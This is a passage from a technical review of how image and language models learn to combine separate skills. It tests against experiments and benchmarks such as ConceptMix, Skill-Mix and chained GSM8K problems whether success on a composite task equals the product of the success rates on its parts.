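Each picture was 28 pixels square and showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which gives eight possible classes. The researchers described each picture with a three-digit code, one digit per attribute, instead of text, because a text encoder might have mixed up the attributes. They trained the model on 5,000 images from four classes: large red circles and the three classes that differ from them in one attribute (large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles). Then they asked it to generate the other four classes.

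*Concept distance* is the number of attributes in which a requested class differs from the nearest training class. Small red triangles, large blue triangles and small blue circles are at distance 1, and small blue triangles are at distance 2.

After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the researchers generated 50 images of each class. They scored the images with three probes, which are simple classifiers for shape, colour and size. The probes made no mistakes on test images from the original dataset.

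The model got rough shapes and sizes right by the fourth epoch, but its objects were mostly red, like three of the four training classes, until about the tenth. It learned to draw blue objects at distance 1 around epoch 20 and small blue triangles only around epoch 40. When the researchers added a fourth attribute, a black or white background, and when they removed the network's attention layers, the model again took longer to learn classes further from the training data.

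For small blue triangles, the researchers plotted two scores. The product of the results for the three attributes stayed low before jumping late in training, while their average climbed smoothly. Colour was the last attribute to become reliable. The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis that progress on separate abilities multiplies.

### One late attribute behind the jump

The multiplied score can't confirm the product model, because the score is itself defined as a product. The paper defines the score in two ways. The main text multiplies the probabilities from the three probes, while the appendix counts the images in which all three attributes are right. Comparing the appendix's score with the product of the three separate accuracies could test the product model, but the paper compares the multiplied score with the average.

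The late improvement in colour is enough to explain the jump. Suppose shape and size are already always right when colour accuracy rises from 10% to 90%. The multiplied score also rises from 10% to 90%, while the average rises only from 70% to 97%. The average looks smoother because the two finished attributes make up two thirds of it. If all three attributes had improved together, each would have had to rise from 46% to 97% to produce the same rise in the multiplied score, and multiplication would have added to the steepness. The experiment was closer to the case with one late attribute, although shape was what held back the small red triangles.

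The timing is harder to reconcile with the product model. Around epoch 20, the diffusion model learned to draw large blue triangles and small blue circles, which together require everything needed for a small blue triangle. If each attribute had a single success rate across all classes, small blue triangles should have followed almost immediately, but they took about 20 more epochs. The probe results show that colour accuracy improved later for classes further from the training data.

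The rate for colour therefore depends on what else the model has to draw. Multiplying the rates is reasonable only if they are measured in the combination of interest, but rates measured that way are of little use for predicting when that combination will start to work. The researchers' toy model leaves out this delay because it assumes that an ability, once learned, is available for every combination.

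### Data thresholds and a failed repair

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training images in a single class from 0 to 300. The model quickly learned to change colour once it had about 10 images of large blue circles. It learned to change shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. The model needed more examples for unseen classes than for training classes, so success on composite tasks can also appear late as the amount of training data grows.

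The researchers suggest that developers may be able to keep a model from learning a harmful concept without removing every example of it, as long as the number left is below the threshold. But a threshold of 10 images for colour would leave little room for error in a large dataset.

In another experiment, the only small objects in the training data were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. The researchers tried to correct this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning with large blue triangles did not fix the error, and fine-tuning with small circles made the model forget classes it had already learned.

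Concept distance alone does not determine whether a model will make this error. The error also occurred with one mirrored version of the original training set, but not with one mirrored version of the misleading set. The researchers attribute it to a bias towards drawing small objects as triangles. They describe concept distance as only a baseline because it counts every attribute equally.

The results partly held on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers used 15,000 faces labelled by gender, smile and hair colour. The model generally learned classes at distance 1 before those at distance 2, but it learned one distance-1 class before the training classes, probably because women outnumbered men in the data. Some classes never reached full accuracy in the available training time. The probes were also less reliable, with accuracies of 96%, 86% and 95%. If their errors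 were independent, even perfectly generated faces would get a multiplied score of only about 78%.

### Abilities that plain prompts do not reveal

Some of the delay may come from how a model interprets a request. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. When the requests used ordinary codes, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, while others never learned the combination.

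The researchers then tried two other ways of getting a small blue circle. In one, they exaggerated the colour code, for example by raising its blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering the red and green values. In the other, they strengthened the component for blue inside the network. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, but not earlier. If they had simply turned the circle blue, they should have worked earlier too.

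In another experiment, the researchers took the part of the finished model that processes the code and put it into earlier versions of the model. With this change, the model began to succeed at about the same point in training as with the other interventions. Late training therefore seems to have mainly connected the code to an ability the model already had.

In the product model, understanding the request is a separate subskill. A model could draw small blue circles reliably when helped and still score near zero with ordinary codes, because this one factor is near zero. A test that uses only plain prompts may therefore make the other abilities seem to emerge later than they did. In a more realistic example, Park and colleagues trained a model on CelebA faces for 2 million steps, and it never produced women with hats from plain prompts, but interventions inside the network produced them from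 about 500,000 steps.

Incomplete labels make this problem worse. In one experiment, the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the prompts for red triangles, then asked the model for blue triangles. Exaggerated codes gave 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary codes still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

### Why some attributes come first

The order in which a model learns attributes depends partly on how much each one changes the image, which Park and colleagues call the concept signal. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the models learn colour sooner, and increasing the difference between large and small circles made them learn size sooner. If one signal was much stronger than the other, a model prompted for an unseen combination first drew something close to one of the training classes and corrected the weaker attribute later, often after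 a sudden change in the direction of learning.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derived this order from a much simpler problem. Their network has to reproduce a list of numbers, each of which stands for one concept. Each group of training examples features a single concept, and the test combines all of them. In a network with one layer that starts from very small weights, the output for concept k reaches this share of its target after training time t:

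1 − e^(−aₖt), where aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

Here μₖ is the strength of the concept's signal, σₖ measures how varied its examples are, and s is the number of concepts. Suppose one of two concepts has twice the signal of the other, and the examples vary little. The network then learns the stronger concept four times as fast. When the weaker one is halfway to its target, the stronger one is 94% of the way to its own. A moderate difference in signal is therefore enough to create a bottleneck like the one for colour.

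Concepts interfere with one another in deeper networks. Early in training, connections between different concepts grow, and by chance they can push the output towards the right combination. The network suppresses these connections as it learns the strongest concept, which undoes some of the apparent progress. The error on the unseen combination can therefore fall, rise and fall again. Yang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a diffusion model that drew circles of different sizes and colours. Performance on a composite task can thus drop for a while, which cannot happen in the 2023 toy model.

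### The variety of combinations in the training data

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studies diffusion models trained on data from artificial grammars with several levels of rules. The models learned to generalise before they began to copy individual training examples, and they learned deeper rules later than shallower ones. A model would therefore fail at a task that depends on a deep rule until it had learned that rule, however well it had learned the others.

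*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes composition as satisfying several constraints at once. The same idea is found in "products of experts", which multiply the probabilities that several component models assign to the same image. This favours images that fit every component, but it doesn't imply that success rates multiply.

The largest controlled study of separate visual skills is *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* by Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who trained models from scratch on simple images that varied in size, position, rotation, count, colour and shape. With a fixed number of images, a model did better on unseen pairs of colour and shape if its training data contained more distinct pairs. Adding more images of the same pairs did not consistently help. Accuracy on unseen pairs was about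 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours per shape, and 100% with six or more. A plot of success against dataset size alone would not show this improvement.

Sethi and colleagues report that skills "mostly fail independently, except position", meaning that a request outside the training range for one skill usually leaves the other skills intact. In a model that handled size, position, shape and colour, a size outside the training range lowered size accuracy to 54.6% and left the others at 100%. A position outside the training range lowered position accuracy to zero, shape to 32% and size to 79.5%, and left colour at 100%, although the requested shapes and sizes were ordinary.

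The product model instead requires that failures on the same image be independent. The results for size and shape allow a rough check. On unseen pairs, the models got the size right in 72.3% of images and the shape right in 93.7%, so the product model predicts that both would be right in 68%. Both were right in about 72%, the highest rate possible given the accuracy for size, because almost every image with the wrong shape also had the wrong size. About 22% of images had only the size wrong and 6% had both wrong, whereas independence would give less than 2% with both wrong. The scoring may account for part of this overlap, since a malformed object is unlikely to match the requested size.

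Another result from the same experiments departs much further from the product model, in the other direction. Models trained on pairs of shape and count got every training pair right. Even when the training data covered 75% of all pairs, shape accuracy on unseen pairs was 10% and count accuracy was 46%. In most images, objects touched and merged into one. Multiplying the near-perfect rates from training would not have predicted this, because the difficulty came from putting the objects together.

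### Real prompts with many requirements

Nobody controls which concepts appear together in the captions used to train text-to-image systems, so researchers can only measure how success falls as prompts include more concepts. In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built prompts from one random object and up to seven extra concepts, such as a colour, a texture or a position, with 300 prompts for each number of extra concepts. OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered a yes-or-no question about each concept, and an image passed only if every answer was yes.

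OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which is now obsolete, performed best in that test. The table compares its results with two predictions from the product model. The first uses the average success rate per concept at each prompt length, and the second uses the 92% rate from the shortest prompts for every length.

| Extra concepts | Concepts to get right | Average success per concept | Prediction from the rate at that length | Prediction from the 92% rate | Measured success on whole prompts |
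|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 92% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 83% | 47% | 72% | 50% |
| 7 | 8 | 71% | 6% | 51% | 8% |

The product model predicts success on whole prompts well from per-concept rates measured at the same prompt length, but badly from rates measured on simple prompts. With seven extra concepts, the simple-prompt rate of 92% per concept would predict 51% success, but the measured rate was 8%. Most of this gap arises because each concept became harder to draw as the prompt got longer. Another system, Playground v2.5, shows the same pattern. From the shortest prompts to the longest, its success rate per concept fell from 84% to 52%, and its success rate on whole prompts fell from 70% to 1%. The 84% rate would have predicted 25% success on the longest prompts.

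Even the close agreement may be partly a coincidence. Some concepts are harder than others, and the product of unequal success rates is lower than their average raised to the number of concepts. Clustered failures have the opposite effect, so the two effects can cancel out.

The absolute numbers also depend on the grader. With another model as grader, DALL-E 3 passed 18% of the longest prompts instead of 8%, and human graders were much more generous than GPT-4o on these prompts. Grading errors also multiply across concepts, so a grader that wrongly rejected 5% of correct concepts would pass only 66% of perfect images with eight concepts.

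Wu and colleagues suspected that the training data was part of the cause. In a sample of captions from LAION, a dataset widely used to train such systems, they found an average of 2.75 kinds of concept per caption and never more than six. Of 882 captions, 476 mentioned a colour, but only 24 mentioned a shape and 20 a spatial relation. The systems' performance followed a similar pattern, good on colours and poor on shapes and positions. This pattern fits the later finding that the variety of combinations matters, although nobody retrained these systems on better captions to test the explanation.

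Rendering text inside an image is a simpler test, because every token has to be right. *FineGRAIN* (2025) reports success rates of 52% for three tokens and 13.6% for ten, with no successes for fifty. Under the product model, the rate for three tokens implies about 80% per token, which predicts 11% for ten tokens and almost zero for fifty. In the same study, the image model Flux succeeded on 10.3% of prompts with two objects and 3.4% of prompts with three. The product model predicts 3.3% for three objects, but the reported percentages match three successes and one success out of 29 prompts, so the agreement is weak evidence.

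*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) notes that image models often meet requirements separately but do much worse when a prompt combines them. The product model predicts such a drop even without interference between the requirements, so the drop by itself does not show that they interfere. In ConceptMix, success per concept also fell, which is evidence of interference.

Researchers still use ConceptMix. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) used it to test Qwen-Image, GPT-Image-1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Others have moved to GenEval 2, a newer benchmark that also breaks prompts into separate requirements. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both an arithmetic and a geometric mean for GenEval 2, much as the 2023 experiment reported an averaged and a multiplied score. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product.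 It is zero if any score is zero, but it doesn't fall just because a prompt has more requirements. If ten requirements each score 90%, the geometric mean is 90%, while the product is 35%.

Long prompts were still difficult for some image models in 2026. *EPIC* (2026) found that FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a relatively small open model, met 79% of individual requirements on GenEval 2 but met every requirement in only 34% of prompts. Success generally fell as the number of requirements grew. If the model met each requirement independently with a 79% chance, it would succeed on about 31% of prompts with five requirements and about 10% of prompts with ten. The published average covers prompts of different lengths, so it can't test this prediction exactly.

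*EPIC* then added a procedure that checks the images and rewrites the prompts. This raised success from 79% to 90% on single requirements and from 34% to 71% on whole prompts, a larger gain on whole prompts than independent failures would predict. If all prompts had the same length and the requirements were independent, the original scores would imply about 4.6 requirements per prompt and the improved ones about 3.3. The prompts had not become shorter, so the remaining failures were probably concentrated in fewer images.

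## How language models learn to combine skills

In ConceptMix, image models drew each concept less reliably when a prompt contained more concepts. Similarly, a language model can be good at two skills and still fail when a task requires both, which suggests that it also has to learn how to combine them.

### The order in which models learn tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as translating a word or giving the "-ing" form of a verb, and 38 composite tasks that chain them together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at intervals over the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where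 accuracy passed 80%.

Different models learned the tasks in much the same order. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 when the orders are identical, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, and later translation. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers set the threshold relative to each model's best score on a task.

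In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of the two simple tasks it was built from. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 cases before both.

A strict product model rules out all 22 of these exceptions. A composite task can't succeed more often than its weakest subskill, so it can't pass 80% before all its subskills do. If two subskills improved together, both would have to reach 89% before the composite reached 80%. Some of the exceptions may be noise, since a small measurement error near the threshold can reverse the order of two tasks. But all three strong exceptions involve giving the first letter of a word, so chance is a less likely explanation for those. Perhaps the models could already find a first letter within a longer task but misunderstood the request when it was the whole task. The success rate measured on the separate task would then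 be too low to use in the product.

The 54 cases that fit the product model support it only weakly, because they include ties and because any theory in which a composite task needs its parts predicts the same order.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of a composite task without testing the model on it. They summarised the network's internal activity on each task as a vector, then estimated the missing curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The average error was about 11 percentage points when they used both simple and composite tasks, but 24 points when they used only simple ones. The correlation between predicted and actual curves changed much less, and rose for two of the nine models. The curves of simple tasks therefore predicted the shape of the composite task's curve fairly well, but not its height.

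They interpret the larger error as a "composition bottleneck", meaning that composite tasks share something their parts lack. Ordinary multiplication could also contribute to the error, because their method adds weighted curves and never multiplies them.

### Skill-Mix and combinations missing from the training data

An earlier test, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), measured how well models could combine randomly chosen skills. It used 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (a basic form of logical argument), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model had to write a short text about a given topic, illustrating every chosen skill in fewer sentences than there were skills. GPT-4 graded the texts. To get full marks, a text had to include every skill, stay on topic, meet the length limit and make sense.

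GPT-4, then the strongest model tested, got full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 68% with three, 52% with four, 36% with five and 29% with six. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 53% with two skills to 4% with five, and most of the other models almost always failed with three. These scores counted the best of three attempts, so they overstate how often a single attempt succeeded. If attempts were independent, GPT-4's 29% with six skills would mean about 11% per attempt. The length limit also made larger combinations harder, for reasons mostly unrelated to the individual skills.

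Models have since improved a great deal. In the related test by Wei, Du and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did almost as well with seven skills as with two.

Yu and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-4 was producing combinations that it had never seen. They estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%, and that the training data contains at most 50 billion such passages. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that contain five particular skills and one particular topic is

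0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

At most 7% of these combinations can therefore appear in the data. In a stricter version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of five-skill combinations. At least five-twelfths of the combinations it succeeded on must therefore have been absent from the data. The argument is much stronger for six skills, because at most 0.1% of combinations appear in the data and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%.

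These frequencies come from RedPajama, an open dataset, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) give 11% instead of 7% for a training set of 2 trillion tokens, and note that GPT-4's may have been larger. That leaves almost no margin for five skills but plenty for six. The independence assumption is the weaker part of the argument, because Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills.

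### Training on single skills and on combinations

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on texts that GPT-4 had written for Skill-Mix. They trained some versions of the models only on texts with one skill, and others also on texts with two or three. If models could combine skills as soon as they had learned them individually, the single-skill texts should have been enough to teach them to do so.

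The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on literary and rhetorical skills. The last two columns compare its success rate on pairs of skills with the product model's prediction, the square of its success rate on single skills.

| Fine-tuning texts | Success with one skill | Success with two skills | Product prediction for two | Measured success divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
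| None | 52% | 17% | 27% | 0.63 |
| One skill | 87% | 15% | 76% | 0.20 |
| One or two skills | 88% | 50% | 77% | 0.65 |
| One, two or three skills | 89% | 51% | 79% | 0.64 |

Training on single skills made the model much better at them but did not improve its success on pairs of skills. Adding texts that combined two skills then more than tripled its success on pairs, although its success on single skills hardly changed, so something other than the single skills must have improved.

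We can represent this by adding a factor to the product:

P = c × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here c is the chance that the model combines the skills successfully when each would have worked. The last column of the table estimates c only roughly, because the scores again count the best of three attempts and the length limit affects single skills and pairs differently. On skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, the original model did better on pairs than the product predicts (28% against 21%), which would put c above 1.

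Any gap can be attributed to a missing factor, so the claim that c reflects a real skill of combining needs evidence that a model can learn it in one place and use it in another. In the training data used by Zhao and colleagues, all the texts with two or three skills used literary and rhetorical skills, but training on them also helped the model combine skills from other categories. Its success rate with three of those other skills was 4% before this training, 5% after training on single skills and 37% after training on combinations. Zhao and colleagues call what the model learned a "meta-skill", but acknowledge that the two groups of skills are closely related.

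Training on at most three skills also helped slightly with larger combinations. Success on literary and rhetorical skills rose from zero to 8% with four skills and 3% with five. The factor c was therefore far from constant, and a model that has learned to combine two skills evidently can't combine five as reliably. For the model trained on all three kinds of text, c was about 0.64 for two skills, 0.34 for three, 0.13 for four and 0.05 for five.

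The other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, behaved differently. Training on single skills alone raised its success on pairs from 18% to 43%, much more than its small gain on single skills would predict. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already better at combining skills, so the training helped it show each skill more clearly within a combination.

### Chains of functions

Small models trained from scratch allow a cleaner test because researchers control all the training data. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers to apply chains of up to five functions to a string of six symbols. Most of the functions replaced each symbol with another according to a fixed table. Each of the five steps in a chain either applied one of four functions or did nothing, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

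Models trained on the functions one at a time didn't learn to chain them. Models trained on only 30 to 100 different chains could carry out all 3,125 almost perfectly if they wrote down the string after every step. Models that had to give the final answer directly failed on new chains even after training on 2,000 others.

Ramesh and colleagues offer a reason for this difference. A model that answers directly must apply every function in one pass through its layers. To apply F and then G, it needs G in a later layer than F, and to apply them in the opposite order it needs another copy of at least one of them. A model that writes down each result can reuse the same layers at every step. Models that answered directly did generalise when one function changed the symbols and the other rearranged them, perhaps because the two operations don't interfere. In that case, training on 250 combinations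 was enough for the model to handle all 625.

They also looked inside a one-layer model that wrote down its steps. At each step, its attention focused on the symbol to be changed and on the instruction naming the current function. Evidence from larger models suggests that the later part of each layer applied the function. In this setting, combining skills is largely a matter of selecting the right function at the right time. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) similarly concludes that larger language models learning a task from examples in the prompt have to identify the task as a composite and match each basic skill to the correct step.

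The order in which models learned short and long chains depended on the training data. Models trained mostly on single functions learned short chains first, as the product model predicts. Models trained on 25 random chains became better at long chains first. If success depends only on the functions in a chain, short chains should be at least as easy as long ones, because in this experiment a short chain is a long one with some steps left empty. But these models had rarely been trained on short chains.

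### Whether a model takes the intermediate step

The product model also assumes that a language model uses the subskills a task appears to need. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) examined this assumption in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* using two-step questions, such as asking for the birth year of a book's author given the book's title. The model could first recall the author and then the birth year, or it could use a learned direct association between the title and the year.

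They first measured how often models got the whole question wrong after answering both steps correctly when asked separately. This "compositionality gap" is close to 1 − c, because it includes only questions for which the model knows both steps. In the Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of questions for which it knew both steps varied between tasks but was not correlated with the share it also answered as a whole.

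Models that reason in writing before they answer had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. This fits the finding that small transformers chain functions much better when they write down each step. However, OpenAI's two models may also differ in other ways, and all these models are now several generations old.

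Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked for the intermediate answer inside the 3-billion-parameter model, using a method that translates the activity of each layer into words. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym usually appeared in the middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear. Most individual answers clearly showed one pattern or the other. Which pattern appeared was only weakly related to accuracy, so the model can answer correctly with or without a visible intermediate answer.

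If a model solves a task by the direct route, the task is not composite for that model, even if it looks composite to the person who wrote it. The model can then succeed at the task more often than at either step. This could also explain some of the cases in which Liu and colleagues saw a composite task emerge before its parts.

### Reinforcement learning on combined tasks

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for a correct final answer, so on a composite task the reward generally depends on getting every subskill right in the same attempt. Researchers have disagreed about whether this training teaches a model new skills or only makes it use existing ones more often. Combining skills is a useful test case because a model can have every subskill a task needs and still not know how to combine them.

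Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a language model a set of functions that transform strings. According to their summary of the work, reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to chain them. Reinforcement learning on chains of two taught it to handle new pairs and longer chains. The ability transferred to a different kind of task if the model already knew the basic skills for that task. Ordinary next-word training on the same data had none of these effects, although ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in the Skill-Mix experiments.

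Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on arithmetic with 11 numbers renamed as arbitrary symbols, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, where each answer was needed for the next problem. Accuracy improved substantially if the fine-tuning had included some chains of two problems, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though the model could solve the problems separately.

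The product model with the extra factor may explain why the two studies differ. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the language model learns nothing about correctness when all eight fail. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of the eight succeeds 34% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that happens only 0.8% of the time. When c is close to zero, the language model almost never receives a reward that could help it learn to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, where an occasional success is more likely. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

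In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that training on the parts isn't enough. They trained models to update data structures, for example by inserting a number at a given position in a list. They trained one version on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on those but carried over poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The two versions trained for the same number of steps, but each sequence contained several operations, so the second version also had more training on the operations themselves.

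He and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the situations in which a model uses each skill. Practice on single insertions always starts from a correct list. In a sequence, the model works on a list produced by its own earlier operations, which may look unlike anything in the single-step exercises. A success rate measured on separate exercises would then overstate how often each step succeeds in a sequence, even if the model had no difficulty choosing the next operation.

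Other studies suggest that how well models combine skills depends on the subject. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that required both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained to write simulations of moving objects passed all the tests on 60–70% of problems that combined skills in new ways. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code, whereas combining two mathematical ideas may require a new line of reasoning. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into pairs in which the second problem used the answer to the first. Training on these pairs improved accuracy on chains of three problems.

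If a pretrained model already had the combinations, it should find them given enough attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. The experiment used artificial symbol-rewriting rules, so it shows that reinforcement learning can build combinations, but not how often it does so in large commercial models.

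### One factor or several

These experiments support treating the ability to combine skills as a subskill, because models can have the component skills without it, learn it through practice, and sometimes apply it to other skills. But a single factor c is too simple to describe this ability. In the Skill-Mix results, c falls as the number of skills grows, and He and colleagues found that the difficulty also depends on how the skills fit together.

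The easiest sequences repeated one operation. Alternating between insertion and deletion was harder, and training on single operations barely improved the models' performance as the number of switches grew. The hardest task required a model to work out results on separate branches and then merge them. All versions of the model performed the single operations almost perfectly. On the whole task, the performance of the version trained only on those operations quickly fell to nearly zero as problems grew. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, but its performance also declined steeply.

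If every join between two skills can fail, a task with n equally good subskills has n − 1 joins, and

P = sⁿ × cⁿ⁻¹

With ten subskills at 99% and a 95% chance of success at each join, P is 57%. If the same 95% applied only once to the whole task, P would be 86%. The formula is still a simplification, since switching and merging probably have different success rates.

Planning may be another missing factor. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Qin and colleagues that divides mathematical problem-solving into planning, execution and verification. Reinforcement learning mostly made execution more reliable on problems for which the model already had an approach, while poor planning kept it from solving less familiar ones.

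Any of these factors can be the late subskill that determines a composite task's curve. If a model learns to combine skills last, tests of the separate skills will not predict the rise in its composite score. After training on single skills, LLaMA-2 had not yet learned to combine them, but a few thousand training examples of skill pairs were enough to teach it.

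## Whether composite accuracy equals the product of separate accuracies

The most direct test of the product model is to measure how often a trained language model gets each part of a short composite question right on its own, multiply those rates, and compare the result with how often it gets the whole question right. If it solves one problem 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time, it should solve both 56% of the time. In most published tests, models do worse than the product, although how researchers make the comparison can account for part of the shortfall.

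### Making a fair comparison

Composite accuracy equals the product of the separate accuracies only if each subtask is as hard within the composite task as it is alone. This condition often fails because a composite prompt is longer, requires several answers in a particular format, and may impose one length limit on all of them.

Averaging accuracies across questions before multiplying them can also distort the prediction. Suppose a test has two composite questions, each with two parts. A model always gets both parts of the first question right, and gets each part of the second right 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60% on the first parts and 60% on the second parts, so multiplying the averages predicts 36%. But the product model, applied to each question separately, predicts 100% success on the first and 4% on the second, an average of 52%.

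Now swap the second parts, so that each question has one part the model always gets right and one it gets right 20% of the time. The averages are still 60%, but the product model now predicts 20% on both questions. A researcher who multiplied averages would think that the model beat the product in the first test and fell short of it in the second, although it matched the product exactly in both. Pairing the parts at random makes the two calculations agree on average. (A later section covers statistical dependence between subskills.)

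Repeated attempts can also create a false shortfall. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves this for a task with two subproblems that succeed at rates a and b. It assumes that the rates are the same alone and in combination, that the two successes are independent, and that separate attempts are independent. A single attempt then succeeds at the rate ab, as the product model requires. But many tests report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for two or more attempts

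1 − (1 − ab)ᵏ < [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ] × [1 − (1 − b)ᵏ]

The product of the separate pass@k scores is higher than pass@k for the whole task, because it also counts cases where one attempt solves the first subproblem and another solves the second, but no attempt solves both. If the model solves each subproblem in 20% of attempts, pass@8 is 83% for each. The product is 69%, but pass@8 for the whole task is 28%. When both success rates are very low, pass@k for the whole task is only about 1/k of the product.

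This affects the Skill-Mix results in the previous section, which counted the best of three attempts. For LLaMA-2 trained on texts with one or two skills, squaring the single-skill score predicted 77% success on pairs, but the model scored 50%. If attempts were independent and all skills equally hard, the correct prediction would be about 59%, which removes most of the apparent shortfall. Under the same assumptions, the correct prediction for the version trained only on single skills is about 57%. It scored 15%, so it did have difficulty combining skills.

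### Early tests on language models

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Press's team gave GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge that required recalling two facts in succession. The models often knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. This gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models got larger. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this result with its own findings on later models.

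Because this measure is computed question by question, it avoids multiplying averages. But lucky answers to the separate steps can inflate it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of two steps right on every question. If researchers select the questions on which it got both steps right, the product model predicts 64% success on the combined versions. They would measure a gap of 36%, even though the model had no difficulty combining the steps.

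In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied how errors grow with the depth of a computation. They gave models multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and represented each solution as a graph of small calculations. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4, for example, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

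Dziri and colleagues then checked every intermediate result in the models' written working. Some mistakes were local, meaning the model had the right inputs but calculated wrongly. More often, a calculation was correct but used a wrong result from an earlier step. They concluded that the models could perform single steps but failed to plan and combine them.

The product model predicts the same pattern, with inherited errors outnumbering new ones, even if combining steps adds no difficulty. If each step in a chain has an independent 10% chance of error, about 35% of chains are still correct after the tenth step. Another 4% first go wrong at that step, and 61% already contain an earlier mistake.

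Two of their other results depart from the product model. When they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even after training on written-out steps. A constant error rate per step would have produced a gradual decline. The models also sometimes reached correct answers despite errors in their working, as in 82.3% of the correct answers on four-digit by two-digit multiplications. Those answers didn't require every written step to be right, so multiplying the steps' success rates would have predicted too few correct answers.

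Dziri and colleagues' theory allows for such recoveries. If each step fails with probability ε, and a step corrects a wrong result with probability at most r, the success rate on very long computations levels off at no more than r/(r + ε). With a 5% error rate and a 1% recovery rate, this upper bound is 17%, whereas the plain product approaches zero.

### Chained school mathematics problems

Hosseini and colleagues made 1,200 pairs of problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, replacing a number in the second problem of each pair with the answer to the first. They defined the reasoning gap as accuracy on the pairs minus the product of the accuracies on the first problems and the second problems. Because they chose the pairs so that the answers would be sensible numbers, there is no obvious reason for hard problems to be paired with other hard ones.

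Most of the models scored below the product of their separate accuracies. In each of four model families, a cheap model scored about as well as an expensive one on single problems, or slightly worse, but its gap below the product was 2 to 12 times larger. One 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics solved over 80% of the problems in a competition mathematics test, but less than 60% of the chained school problems.

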